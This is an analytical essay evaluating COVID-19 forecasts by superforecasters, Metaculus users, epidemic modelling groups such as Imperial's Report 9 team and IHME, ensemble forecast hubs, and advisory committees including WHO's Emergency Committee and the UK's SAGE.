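In March 2022 Good Judgment published *COVID-19*, a review of its superforecasters' work on nine questions about the return to normal life, such as when New York's public schools would teach in person again and when Disney World's Magic Kingdom would reopen. Averaged over the time each question was open, the forecasts scored below 0.2 on the 0-to-2 scale for eight of the nine questions and below 0.1 for six. By the review's own standard, a score below 0.1 is highly accurate and a score above 0.6 means the forecasters were confident and wrong.

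Some of these forecasts were impressive. From the day the question on the return of American baseball or football opened, the superforecasters favoured June or July, and baseball returned on 23 July. In April 2020 many commentators had doubted that either sport would have a season that year. The superforecasters reasoned mostly from the money at stake and from leagues that had already restarted elsewhere. Their weakest result, 0.298, was on when German football's top division would readmit the public. Fans returned in September. The superforecasters had favoured the right answer since early July, but they moved away from it in August when Chancellor Angela Merkel ruled out an early return.

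This review is a company's account of its own product. Good Judgment says that its superforecasters worked on more than 40 COVID-19 questions that came due between March 2020 and August 2021, including some about cases and deaths. The review scores nine of them, none about cases or deaths. It also repeats the "eerily accurate" headline of the TIME article that counted the WHO question as a success, and it compares the forecasts with press statements rather than with other people's numerical forecasts on the same questions. The review is decent evidence that superforecasters can predict what leagues, companies and governments will do, but it provides very little evidence about whether they could predict an epidemic.

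### Metaculus users and the surveyed experts

In March 2020, platform users and experts answered different questions, so any comparison between them was indirect. On 20 April, Metaculus joined the weekly expert surveys run by McAndrew and Reich. According to dan's announcement on the site, *The Lightning Round Tournament*, Metaculus users received the same questions as the experts and had 30 hours to answer. Both sets of forecasts went to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

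The experts were ahead on the first results, but Metaculus users overtook them as more outcomes came in. Metaculus published a comparison after four surveys, when eight questions had clear answers. On the four that asked for probabilities, the average Brier score was 0.66 for the experts and 0.30 for Metaculus users. On the other four, Metaculus compared the median forecasts with the outcome.

| Question | Outcome | Error of experts' median | Error of Metaculus median |
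|---|---|---|---|
| US deaths by 9 May | 72,527 | 3.6% | 12.2% |
| Illinois deaths by 9 May | 3,349 | 16.9% | 23.3% |
| Louisiana deaths by 9 May | 2,267 | 24.1% | 3.0% |
| Georgia, average daily cases in the week of 9 May | 659 | 58.4% | 6.5% |
| Average | | 25.8% | 11.2% |

Most of the gap in the averages comes from Georgia, and the Georgia figure is open to challenge. Metaculus used the experts' forecast for a state that eased its restrictions, whereas McAndrew and Reich matched Georgia with the stricter scenario. The experts' forecast for the stricter scenario was 487, which is 26% below the outcome of 659. Without Georgia, the average error is 14.9% for the experts and 12.8% for Metaculus users, although the experts were closer on two of the three questions.

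Metaculus's advantage on probabilities is harder to dismiss. Its users gave a 63% probability to the correct range for US cases on 10 May, and the experts gave it 24%. Part of the difference may come from how the forecasts were combined. The experts were weighted equally, so disagreement among them widened their combined forecast, while Metaculus gave more weight to users with good records. Where both groups gave intervals, Metaculus's were on average 27% narrower. Combining both groups' answers by the same rule would have been a fairer test of who knew more.

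Metaculus left out one question because its wording was ambiguous. The question was how many US cases a tracking spreadsheet would show at 4 p.m. on 26 April. Users disagreed about whether that day's update would have appeared by then, so some forecast the count for the 25th and others the count for the 26th. The experts did better on this question, with a Brier score of 0.73 against 1.10 for Metaculus. Including it would narrow Metaculus's lead but not close it.

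Eight questions over a few weeks, several about the same national count, cannot establish which group is better. The comparison also began after the period when a good forecast would have been most valuable. But it does show that unpaid generalists could match infectious-disease modellers on short-range questions once data were plentiful.

Later studies pooled the two kinds of forecaster instead of comparing them. McAndrew and colleagues invited 16 infectious-disease experts to forecast alongside Metaculus users in the first half of 2021, and combined their answers with those from Good Judgment Open and with computer models. In *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures*, Codi, Luk and colleagues (2022) analysed 2,021 forecasts by 404 people on the two sites over the same months. The median of their equally weighted pool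 was closer to the truth than 62% of the individual forecasts, and than 75% of those about weekly deaths. Its average error was 7% for weekly deaths but 57% for the share of infections due to new variants. The variant questions had much less past data to extrapolate from, and in that respect they were the most like the questions of February 2020.

### Speed, revision and a public record

The platforms' clearest advantage was speed. Metaculus opened a question about total infections on 19 January, three days before WHO's mission to Wuhan reported evidence of spread between people and a month before the first survey of US modellers. Later that month, when most official advice was in words, Metaculus users put the chance of more than 100 million deaths by the end of the year at about 3%, according to a comment on the forum post *Concerning the recent Wuhan coronavirus outbreak*. The final median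 on that question about deaths, in November, was 2.04 million, with half the probability between 1.52 and 2.91 million. Sixteen months after the year ended, Metaculus settled the question at 5.08 million, probably using a later estimate rather than the official counts that users had been watching.

In Axios's *The superforecasting guide to accurately predicting the coronavirus* (2020), Good Judgment's chief executive, Warren Hatch, said that experts too often make "one-and-done" forecasts. Frequent revision did help the superforecasters on vaccines. In May 2020 they gave only a 9% chance to a widely available vaccine before April 2021, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *'Superforecasters' Say a Covid-19 Vaccine Is Still a Ways Off* (2020). By the summer they considered a vaccine by early 2021 increasingly likely, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Getting It Righter*. But a domain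 expert, Anthony Fauci, the head of the US institute for infectious diseases, had already been closer in late May, when he saw a "good chance" of a vaccine by the end of the year. A superforecaster whom Law interviewed thought mid-2021 more realistic. The US regulator authorised the first vaccine in December. On the WHO question, the forecast stayed at 3% for two weeks even though it could be revised.

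Both platforms kept dated records, which made it possible to score the forecasts above. In March 2020, one Metaculus user asked the others to predict the site's average score on COVID-19 questions the following January.

The platforms were less useful for explaining their forecasts. Michael Jackson, an epidemiological researcher at the health provider Kaiser Permanente, told Law that superforecasters are a "black box" whose methods other scientists cannot review. Good Judgment's dashboard published some of the forecasters' comments, but other scientists could not rerun these with different assumptions, as they could a model. Philip Tetlock, a co-founder of Good Judgment, conceded that the experts had been "really good at warning us about the fundamental danger" but claimed that superforecasters were better at adapting to later developments. The results fit that division fairly well. The platforms'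 best forecasts concerned reopening dates and case counts a week ahead, when forecasters already had plenty of information. The 3% forecast was made in a month when governments still had time to prepare.

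## How well did the modelling groups do, and did combining models help?

Models appealed to governments choosing between policies in March 2020 because modellers could rerun them under different assumptions. This flexibility also caused confusion, because some groups calculated what would happen if a government did nothing while others forecast what would actually happen, and many readers took both for predictions.

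### From data to a death toll

A transmission model starts from how the virus passes between people. The simplest kind, the SIR model, divides a population of *N* people into those who are susceptible (*S*), infectious (*I*) or recovered (*R*), and updates the three numbers day by day:

new infections per day = β × *S* × *I* / *N*

recoveries per day = γ × *I*

Here β is the number of people an infectious person would infect each day if nobody were immune, and 1/γ is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Dividing β by γ gives the basic reproduction number, R0, the number of people one case infects at the start. The epidemic grows while each case infects more than one other person and shrinks once too few susceptible people are left. If R0 is 2.4 and everyone mixes equally with everyone else, about 88% of the population eventually catches the virus. The death toll is the number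 of infections times the infection fatality rate, the share of infected people who die.

A curve-fitting model leaves out infection, so the modeller doesn't need to know how infectious the virus is. The modeller picks a family of curves, finds the one closest to the deaths reported so far and extends it into the future. Petropoulos and Makridakis (2020), in *Forecasting the novel coronavirus COVID-19*, did something similar with confirmed cases, assuming that the past pattern would continue. But the rising part of a curve gives very little information about when it will turn, so the modeller has to get the turning point from somewhere else.

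Both kinds of model are very sensitive to the growth rate early on. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, explain this with the formula for exponential growth, in which a starting number *X*₀ grows at a rate *r* for a time *t*:

*X* = *X*₀ × e^(*rt*)

Because *r* is in the exponent, a small error in *r* produces a large error in the forecast. If 100 infections double every three days, there are 102,400 after 30 days, but if they double every four days, there are about 18,100. The daily growth rates, 26% and 19%, would be hard to tell apart in the patchy data of early March. Uncertainty about the rate also raises the expected number of infections. The average of the two outcomes is about 60,000, whereas a modeller who used the average of the two rates would forecast 43,000.

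### Report 9 as a scenario projection

Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) used a much more detailed transmission model in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, usually known as Report 9. Imperial College London published it on 16 March, and UK government advisers discussed it that day. *Science and policy in extremis* gives the same date for a major change in the advisers' approach.

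The team built a simulated population from census data and assigned people to households, schools and workplaces. In the simulation, about a third of infections happened at home, a third at school or work and a third elsewhere. The team set R0 at 2.4, based on the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan, and adjusted the number of infections arriving from abroad until the simulation matched the deaths recorded by 14 March. They used Chinese data to estimate a fatality rate of 0.9% for Britain's population.

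With no control measures and no change in people's behaviour, the simulation projected that 81% of the population would be infected, with 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the US. As a rough check on the British figure, 81% of about 65 million people is 53 million, and a 0.9% fatality rate among them gives about 470,000 deaths. The simulation's total differs somewhat because it used a separate fatality rate for each age group.

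The table gives the British results for R0 = 2.4. The three-month figures come from applying the percentage reductions in Report 9 to 510,000.

| Policy | Projected deaths |
|---|---|
| No action | 510,000 |
| Schools and universities closed for three months | about 500,000 |
| People with symptoms isolate at home for three months | about 420,000 |
| The same, and their households quarantine | about 350,000 |
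| The same, and people over 70 keep their distance for four months | about 250,000 |
| Isolation, quarantine and distancing by everyone, over two years | 85,000–98,000 |
| Isolation, distancing by everyone and school closure, over two years | 12,000–53,000 |
| All four measures, over two years | 8,700–39,000 |

In the two-year policies, general distancing and school closure started when weekly intensive-care cases passed a threshold and stopped when they fell well below it. The ranges reflect thresholds from 60 to 400 cases. Stricter measures sometimes saved fewer lives. Three months of isolation, quarantine and general distancing cut deaths by only 13–19%, compared with 31% for isolation and quarantine alone, because more people were still susceptible when the measures ended and the virus returned.

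The uncertainty about R0 mattered much more for some rows than others. With no action, raising R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 increased deaths by only about a third, from 410,000 to 550,000, because an uncontrolled epidemic soon runs out of people to infect. With isolation, quarantine and general distancing at the lowest threshold, deaths more than doubled, from 47,000 to 110,000. Those measures hold each case to roughly one new infection, so a slightly more infectious virus can turn a shrinking epidemic into a growing one.

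Imperial's figure of 510,000 UK deaths was a projection of what would happen without any control measures or change in behaviour, a scenario Ferguson and colleagues called "unlikely". The UK went into lockdown a week after the projection was published, and had recorded 75,346 deaths by the end of 2020. The gap between the two numbers combines the effect of the lockdown, the effect of people's own caution and any error in the model, and the final count isn't enough to separate them. Critics who have treated the whole gap as Imperial's error are therefore mistaken.

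Some parts of Report 9 can be checked, however. Its fatality rate held up fairly well against a later Imperial estimate of 1.2%, which Recchia and colleagues used to score their UK survey. Its projections for the strictest policies look too optimistic, since the UK's deaths in 2020 alone exceeded the two-year totals in the last two rows. That comparison is rough, though, because the government relaxed its measures over the summer and did not follow the thresholds.

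In late March, Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that UK deaths were unlikely to exceed 20,000. He was forecasting deaths under lockdown, though some commentators took this as a retraction of the 510,000. The forecast was poor, as the first wave alone killed about 40,000 people.

A better criticism of Report 9 is that it gave a single death toll for each combination of policy, threshold and R0. The economic critique *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* calls this kind of modelling "incredible certitude". Report 9 put the fatality rate between 0.4% and 1.4%, so its estimate of 510,000 deaths could have been anywhere from about 230,000 to 790,000. Modellers at LSHTM, a public health university in London, did give a range of 250,000 to 470,000 deaths for a UK epidemic without control measures. An adviser who saw both results would have learned that the danger was very large, but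 uncertain by a factor of two or three.

### The IHME forecast

The figure of 81,000 US deaths that the federal government used in late March came from a model by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. The model predicted that the outbreak would be over by early August. Unlike Report 9's figure of 2.2 million, the 81,000 was a forecast. It assumed that states would introduce and keep distancing measures, as the researchers expected.

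For its first model, IHME fitted an S-shaped curve to each state's total deaths. This made the curve for daily deaths a symmetrical bell, so the model assumed that daily deaths would fall as fast as they had risen. In New York and Italy, actual daily deaths fell much more slowly. To estimate when deaths would peak, IHME relied heavily on data from Wuhan, the only place where daily deaths had clearly peaked by then, although Wuhan's lockdown was far stricter than any in the US.

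The more serious fault was that the model could not produce a second wave. It used a bell curve, which does not rise again after it falls, and it did not track how many people were still susceptible. A transmission model would have shown that most Americans had not been infected and that the virus would spread again when restrictions ended. Ferguson and colleagues had described this rebound ten days earlier.

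IHME's forecast dropped to about 60,000 deaths in April, and the actual count passed that number before the month ended. In early May IHME added a transmission model, which raised the forecast to about 135,000. By early August roughly 150,000 Americans had died. This was still inside the March forecast's 95% interval of about 38,000 to 162,000, so that forecast would pass a simple coverage check. But about 1,000 people were dying every day when it had predicted almost no deaths, and it would have badly misled a hospital planning for the end of the outbreak.

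### The charge that forecasting failed

*Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, June 2020) argued that the failures went far beyond one model. New York's governor had said the state might need up to 140,000 hospital beds, but on 10 April it had 18,569 COVID-19 patients in hospital. A Massachusetts General Hospital simulation suggested that lifting restrictions in Georgia could lead to more than 23,000 deaths within a month, but there were 896. Eight models' forecasts of national deaths in the same week, made about three weeks ahead, ranged from 2,419 to 11,190. Ioannidis and colleagues blamed poor data, unrealistic assumptions about how people mix, undisclosed methods and groupthink. They also argued that the errors did harm, because hospitals delayed cancer treatment to make room for patients who never came and New York sent infected patients to nursing homes.

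Some of these examples are weak. The bed figure was an upper limit and the Georgia figure was a scenario, so they have the same problem as the comparison with 510,000. One prediction listed as a failure turned out to be correct. Ashish Jha of Harvard said on 10 June that the US would pass 200,000 deaths in September. Ioannidis and colleagues listed this as doubtful because daily deaths had since fallen, but the count passed 200,000 on 22 September.

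Criticism of the next-day forecasts seems harder to answer, because no policy could have changed the outcome overnight. Ioannidis and colleagues report that in most states, four models' forecasts of daily deaths were within 10% of the truth less than 20% of the time. But this test is much too strict for small states. If a state reports five deaths, a forecast within 10% has to be exactly five. Even a forecaster who knew that the average was five would be right on only about 18% of days, because daily counts vary by chance. The results for the models' 95% intervals are more damaging, since a good interval allows for chance. Only one of the four models had intervals that contained the truth nearly 95% of the time.

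Gelman (2020), in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, agreed that IHME's forecasts had many problems but objected to treating them as typical of more serious models. Gelman, a statistician who had worked with members of the Imperial team, considered their models imperfect but transparent. He also pointed out that Ioannidis had himself wrongly forecast fewer than 40,000 US deaths that season. That forecast appeared on 9 April, and the count passed 40,000 within two weeks. Ioannidis then added what he called "a fool's confession" to his paper, explaining that he had lacked data on nursing homes and had let himself be quoted as an expert.

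Taleb and colleagues thought both the forecasters and their critics were wrong. They saw little use in forecasting a single number because pandemic deaths are fat-tailed, meaning a few extreme events account for most of the harm. They wanted governments to act early against the extreme cases, as the Dutch build dykes for exceptional floods rather than the average sea level. They added that a forecast can't be fairly judged by its later accuracy if it causes people to act.

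Ioannidis and colleagues replied that serious modellers already forecast whole distributions, and that a long lockdown costs much more than a dyke. They also asked how unlikely a disaster must be before a government can ignore it, whether 0.1%, 0.001% or far less. That is a strong objection, because a government preparing for the worst cannot know when to stop unless someone estimates how likely the worst is.

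Forecasts can cause action that changes the outcome, but this point can also be used to protect any forecast from criticism. Imperial College London later estimated, in *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths*, how many lives the measures in 11 countries had saved by early May 2020. The estimate compares actual deaths with a model's figure for deaths without those measures, so it is not evidence that the model's figure was right. Ioannidis and colleagues warned against explaining the gap between predicted and actual deaths in this way. Part of the remedy is to forecast outcomes under several policies, as the surveyed US experts did for three states.

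The charge was fair criticism of many long-range forecasts and of intervals that were too narrow, but it was much too broad as a verdict on all epidemic modelling. Ioannidis and colleagues themselves wanted to improve models rather than abandon them. In June 2020, nobody could say whether combining models would help, because too few forecasts had reached their target dates.

### The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub

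Reich's laboratory and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up the Forecast Hub in April 2020. Each week, modelling groups submitted forecasts in a common format, and the Hub combined them into a single forecast, called an ensemble. By May 2022, the Hub had collected more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

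*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored the forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021, in 55 places, including every state and the US as a whole. Twenty-eight models had submitted enough forecasts to qualify, counting the ensemble and a baseline that assumed next week's deaths would be about the same as last week's. The ensemble was more accurate over the whole period than every model that contributed to it. Individual models did well in some places and months and badly in others, and about a third of the models were less accurate than the baseline.

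Cramer and colleagues found that errors 20 weeks ahead were three to five times as large as errors one week ahead. The Hub had asked for forecasts that allowed for every possible change in policy and behaviour, but only seven of the 28 models made explicit assumptions about how social distancing would change. Changes in distancing matter a great deal over several months, but they hardly affect deaths over one or two weeks, because most of the people who will die in that time are already infected.

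The results for cases were much worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* covers about 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams, made one to four weeks ahead. Ensembles again did best. But when cases were growing in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, the forecasts' 95% intervals contained the true number less than half the time. Health officials most need a warning in those weeks, and an ensemble can't provide it if nearly all the forecasts it combines extend the current trend.

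A more critical study, *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, found that about two-thirds of the case models listed by the CDC did worse than assuming no change, and that ensembles had no advantage. It measured the average percentage error of single-number forecasts, whereas the evaluations that favoured the ensemble also scored the ranges around them. Much of an ensemble's advantage may lie in those ranges, since combining models reduces the influence of the ones that are far too confident. If so, someone who needs only a best guess for next week's cases would gain less from an ensemble than someone deciding how many spare beds to keep.

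None of these evaluations covers February or March 2020, when governments made their most important choices. The Hub had only four eligible models forecasting deaths when the scored period began in late April.

### Running several models in rounds

The Hub combined forecasts, but a government deciding whether to reopen workplaces needs to compare what would happen under different policies. Models can disagree about this simply because their makers understood the question differently. In May 2020, Shea, Runge and colleagues proposed a procedure for comparing policies with several models in *Harnessing multiple models for outbreak management*. Decision-makers first state the policies they are considering and the outcomes they care about. Several groups then model every policy independently. The groups meet to compare results, clear up differences in how they read the question and share useful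 data, but they do not have to agree. Each group then runs its model again, and a coordinator combines the second set of results.

The groups first work independently because a group that has seen a famous result may adjust its own assumptions until it gets something similar. They then discuss their work before giving final answers, so that accidental differences aren't mistaken for scientific ones. Any differences that remain after the second round should reflect real disagreement about the disease or about how people behave.

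Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023) reported a trial of the procedure in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*. The trial used seventeen models to compare four strategies for a mid-sized US county, from keeping nonessential workplaces closed for six months to reopening them immediately. The models' estimates of the number of infections varied widely, but their rankings of the strategies were largely the same. In the combined results, up to half the population could be infected after a full reopening, and keeping workplaces closed reduced the median number of infections by 82%. Six months later, outbreaks in real counties of that size agreed well with the combined projections.

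The models' disagreement therefore mattered less for choosing a strategy than it seemed to. An official who wanted to minimise infections could act on the ranking without knowing which model was right. The ranking did not show whether the benefit justified six months of closures, and the trial found no compromise that limited both infections and closures well. The trial also had no comparison group that skipped the discussion, so it does not show how much the second round added.

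### Human crowds against models

*Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (2022) tested a crowd of researchers and volunteers against an ensemble of models. The crowd's forecasts of cases two weeks ahead had an error score 11% lower than the ensemble's, even though the crowd was overconfident. For deaths, the crowd's error score was 26% higher. Much of the same team repeated the exercise in *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024).

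*Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (Munday, Rosello and colleagues, 2025) summarises both studies as finding that people tended to do better on cases and the model ensemble did better on deaths, including when only self-declared experts were counted. The UK result is weaker, because the crowd and the ensemble performed similarly overall and which came out ahead depended partly on how they were scored.

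A likely reason for the pattern is that deaths follow cases by a few weeks. A model can work out next week's deaths from cases already reported, a calculation that is easier for computers than for people. The number of new cases depends more on things that have not yet entered the data, such as a school holiday or a rule the government has just announced, which people can take into account.

Munday and colleagues made a similar comparison during an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 40 interviews covering November 2019 to March 2020, 15 experts forecast how many cases particular health zones would report in the following month. Each expert placed 20 chips, each representing a 5% probability, on ranges of case numbers. The researchers compared the answers with two models of how the disease spreads between zones. In one, infection could pass only between neighbouring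 zones, while in the other it could travel further, but less easily as the distance grew.

The average of the experts' probabilities scored about as well as the models overall, and no expert beat that average over the whole study. The models were better than the experts at predicting whether a zone would have at least two cases. The experts overestimated the probability of this and tended to underestimate the probability of 20 or more cases. For January, they gave no chance that the zone of Beni would reach 20 cases, and it reported 22.

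The experts also did better than the models in March, when they broadly expected no cases and both models did particularly badly. Experts could also nominate zones outside the standard list that they thought were at risk. On those zones, their average beat both models every month, and adding the models to it made the forecast worse. The sample was small, and most of the correct answers were "no cases" because the outbreak was ending. Some experts may also have seen the models' forecasts online, which would have made the two sources look more alike than they were.

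## How well did official advisory committees do?

An official committee usually gives a single piece of advice, so the people who act on it may never learn how much its members disagreed. The advice can go wrong in two ways. A forecasting error is a mistaken belief about the disease, for example about how fast it is spreading. A procedural error is a fault in how the committee turns its members' beliefs into advice, such as leaving out a possibility that several of them took seriously. Better data would prevent many forecasting errors but few procedural ones.

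### WHO's Emergency Committee

Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country, WHO's director-general can declare a public health emergency of international concern. The term means an extraordinary event that endangers other countries by spreading across borders and may need a coordinated response. A committee of outside experts advises the director-general, who makes the final decision (WHO, 2020).

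The committee first met on 22 and 23 January 2020. Its chair, Didier Houssin, said half of the members wanted to declare an international emergency, according to *Neither severity, source nor extent of virus' transmission completely known yet* (2020) in Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine. The committee still formally advised that the outbreak was not an international emergency, and recommended meeting again within days. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the director-general, cited the division when he declined to declare an emergency, Healio's *WHO* (2020) reported.

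Because WHO's Emergency Committee had to answer yes or no, its even split became a "no", the same formal answer that a unanimous committee would have given if it saw no danger. The *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020) did disclose "divergent views", but not how many members were on each side or how likely they thought the virus was to spread worldwide. Several members thought a declaration premature, partly because of its "restrictive and binary nature", and the committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. Some members on opposite sides may therefore have had much the same forecast and disagreed only about what the label should mean.

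By the second meeting, on 30 January, China's confirmed cases had risen from 557 to 7,711. WHO (2020) also reported 83 cases in 18 other countries. Seven of those people had not travelled to China, and the virus had spread between people in three of the countries. This time the committee recommended a declaration. A 14-fold rise in a week implies that cases were doubling in under two days, faster than modellers estimated for the epidemic, so much of the rise probably came from laboratories catching up with earlier infections.

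The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the international response at the request of WHO's member states, concluded in May 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an international emergency by 22 January. It recommended that WHO take a precautionary approach to future declarations about respiratory infections. But it found that most countries did little in the weeks after WHO declared the emergency on 30 January, so declaring it a week earlier might not have made much difference.

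The first decision looks more like a procedural error than a forecasting one. Half the committee already saw an emergency, and nobody had set out how much agreement a declaration needed. A false alarm would have reduced trade and damaged WHO's credibility, which had already suffered when critics accused it of exaggerating the 2009 influenza pandemic. But if missing an emergency does much more harm than a false alarm, an even split is a good reason to declare an emergency.

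### How SAGE arrived at one view

The UK government took most of its scientific advice from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, chaired it with Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer. Its modelling subgroup, SPI-M-O, compared results from several universities and agreed a joint statement. SAGE then discussed that statement alongside evidence from other fields, and its secretariat wrote minutes for the two chairs to approve.

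*Core decision-making and political governance* (Hallett, 2025), a report by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, traces the single statement to a review of the 2009 influenza pandemic, which recommended that governments receive unified advice. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, estimated that agreeing on the statement took at most two days. Heather Hallett, who chaired the inquiry, considered this worthwhile, although an epidemic that doubles every 3.3 days grows by about half in two days.

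SPI-M-O's *Consensus Statement on 2019 Novel Coronavirus (Covid-19)* (2020), dated 2 March, said it was "highly likely" that the virus was already spreading steadily in the UK. The subgroup estimated that if the virus spread as it had in Wuhan, about 80% of the population would be infected, and between 0.5% and 1% of those infected would die. For a population of 67 million, that comes to between about 270,000 and 540,000 deaths. The statement doesn't give this total and refers readers to a separate document for the worst case. But the subgroup's agreed figures already implied the danger described in Report 9, the Imperial projection published two weeks later.

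The statement gives ranges for most quantities, which is better than giving single figures, but it does not say how confident the modellers were that each range contained the true value. A reader could take "4–6 days" as almost certain to contain the true value or as only more likely than not to contain it.

### The doubling time

On 10 February, SPI-M-O (2020) estimated that infections in Hubei had been doubling every three to five days, but by mid-March SAGE was using longer doubling times for the UK (*SAGE 16 minutes*, 2020; *SAGE 17 minutes*, 2020). SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020) and *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020) corrected these figures. By 29 March, SAGE's *Reasonable Worst Case Planning Scenario* (2020) assumed a doubling time of 3.3 days before any control measures.

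| Date | Group | What was doubling | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | SPI-M-O | Epidemic in Hubei | 3–5 days |
| 2 March | SPI-M-O | Epidemic in Wuhan | 4–6 days |
| 16 March | SAGE | UK cases | 5–6 days |
| 18 March | SAGE | UK cases | 5–7 days |
| 20 March | SPI-M-O | UK intensive-care cases | 3–5 days |
| 23 March | SAGE | UK intensive-care patients | 3–4 days |
| 29 March | SAGE | UK infections before control measures | 3.3 days |

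SAGE expected any new measure to take two to three weeks to show an effect. In two weeks, infections increase about sixfold if they double every 5.5 days and 19-fold if they double every 3.3 days. A minister who relied on the longer doubling time would have greatly underestimated how many people would fall ill before a lockdown could take effect.

The mistake was partly an understandable forecasting error. Testing was scarce, and even the corrected figures were uncertain. SPI-M-O pointed out on 20 March that infections caught inside hospitals might be making intensive-care cases grow faster than the epidemic outside. But the range of 18 March excluded the value that SAGE adopted 11 days later, and it barely touched the range that SAGE's own modellers had given for Hubei in February. A wider range would have been more honest and more useful, because ministers would have known that they might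 have much less time than they thought.

Other estimates were available outside the minutes. On 17 March, Neil Ferguson of Imperial, a member of both groups, told the journalist Robert Peston that the new baseline was 4.3 days. In *Has Boris Johnson moved fast enough to suppress coronavirus outbreak*, Peston (2020) recalled being taken aback ten days later when a minister announced that cases were doubling every three to four days. The government did not publish the minutes of the 18 March meeting until 29 May, so outside scientists could not challenge the figure of five to seven days while it still mattered.

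People still dispute when SAGE learned of the faster growth. Vallance told MPs in July 2020 that the modellers had seen a three-day doubling time in mid-March, and that SAGE had then advised the government to bring in the remaining measures. Climate scientists who blog as julesandjames (2023) told the Inquiry that documents from the time do not support this account. The minutes support their view, since SAGE's doubling times on 16 and 18 March were much longer than three days. Individual modellers may well have seen faster growth in their own data before then, but that would not show that the committee advised ministers on that basis.

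SAGE improved its advice while it was still underestimating how fast the epidemic was spreading. On 16 March it called for additional social distancing "as soon as possible", citing accumulating data, including data on how many intensive-care patients hospitals could treat. By 20 March, SPI-M-O thought London would very likely run out of intensive-care capacity by the end of the month even if the government acted that day. It added that it could not meaningfully model the effect of further measures because too much was uncertain. The government ordered a lockdown three days later without a reliable estimate of what the lockdown would achieve.

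### Dissent in the minutes

The minutes of SAGE's four meetings between 13 and 23 March 2020 record no minority opinions. On some points, members may all have agreed. *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020) describes the group as "unanimous" that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak, and calls this a near certainty for countries such as China once they relaxed their measures. This forecast is almost impossible to score because it had no deadline. China did have a huge wave when it gave up its strict controls, but that was in December 2022, after most of its population had been vaccinated. The group's agreement that a second peak would come did not settle how much a country could gain by delaying it, which was the more useful question.

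SAGE's modelling subgroup, SPI-M-O, backed school closures two days before SAGE did. In its *Consensus view on behavioural and social interventions* (2020), from 16 March, the subgroup agreed that general social distancing and school closures should be added to the other measures "as soon as practical". According to its minutes from the same day, SAGE considered school closure one of the less effective single measures and asked for more modelling. Ministers who read only SAGE's minutes would not have known that the modellers already favoured the stronger package.

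The wording of the minutes also affected how urgent the advice sounded. In the published minutes of 13 March, SAGE thought the UK "may therefore be further ahead" on the epidemic curve than it had believed. Another version, *Fifteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19)* (2020), reads "we are further ahead". That version also recommends household isolation "as soon as practical", where the published one has "soon, provided they can be done well and equitably". Neither version is marked as a draft. A stated probability would have been harder to strengthen or weaken by changing a single verb.

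Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist who took part in SPI-M-O, told the Inquiry that there was too much emphasis on consensus and that minority views did not always reach ministers. Whitty called this a "potential weakness", but added that he and Vallance described the range of opinion when they briefed the prime minister, Boris Johnson, and that officials could attend SAGE's meetings. As Hallett notes, spoken briefings only helped the people in the room. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) heard that on 10 March Ferguson had bypassed the committee and emailed an Imperial paper on the timing of measures to an adviser in Downing Street, because he was keen for Johnson to see it. The BBC's *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told* reported that three months later, when SAGE members were arguing publicly that lockdown should have come earlier, Johnson asked in a message "why they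 didn't make their anxieties public at the time".

Jonathan Van-Tam, one of Whitty's deputies, made the best case for consensus. He argued that if ministers heard several conflicting opinions, they would ask the chief advisers which one to believe, and the decision would rest on one person's view. GO-Science (2024), the government office that ran SAGE's secretariat, told the Inquiry that the structure was fit for purpose and that seeking consensus did not require suppressing dissent. Hallett agreed that the system had been effective on balance, but wanted future minutes to state how confident the group was, what was uncertain and why. SAGE had sometimes graded its confidence in 2020, and Whitty regretted that it had not done so from the start. Advisory groups in Scotland and Wales already reported when their members did not agree, so a committee can give a central view without hiding disagreement.

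### What the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded

The Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, covered the years before the pandemic. In the BBC's summary, the UK had "failed citizens" with flawed plans. The report found that the government had prepared mainly for influenza, that ministers had received too narrow a range of scientific opinion, and that groupthink often weakened the advice. It also found that advisers lacked the freedom to express differing views, and recommended bringing in outsiders to challenge plans.

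The November 2025 report found similar weaknesses in how SAGE chose its experts. Vallance and Whitty drew up the first list of invitees with the secretariat, and Vallance acknowledged a tendency to choose people who were already "known". Leon Danon, a modeller at the University of Bristol, told the Inquiry that researchers from Imperial and LSHTM dominated SPI-M-O and that this made its advice less robust. Whitty replied that a committee that included every possible group would have had less time for real scientific argument. Hallett recommended a permanent register of experts, refreshed through open applications.

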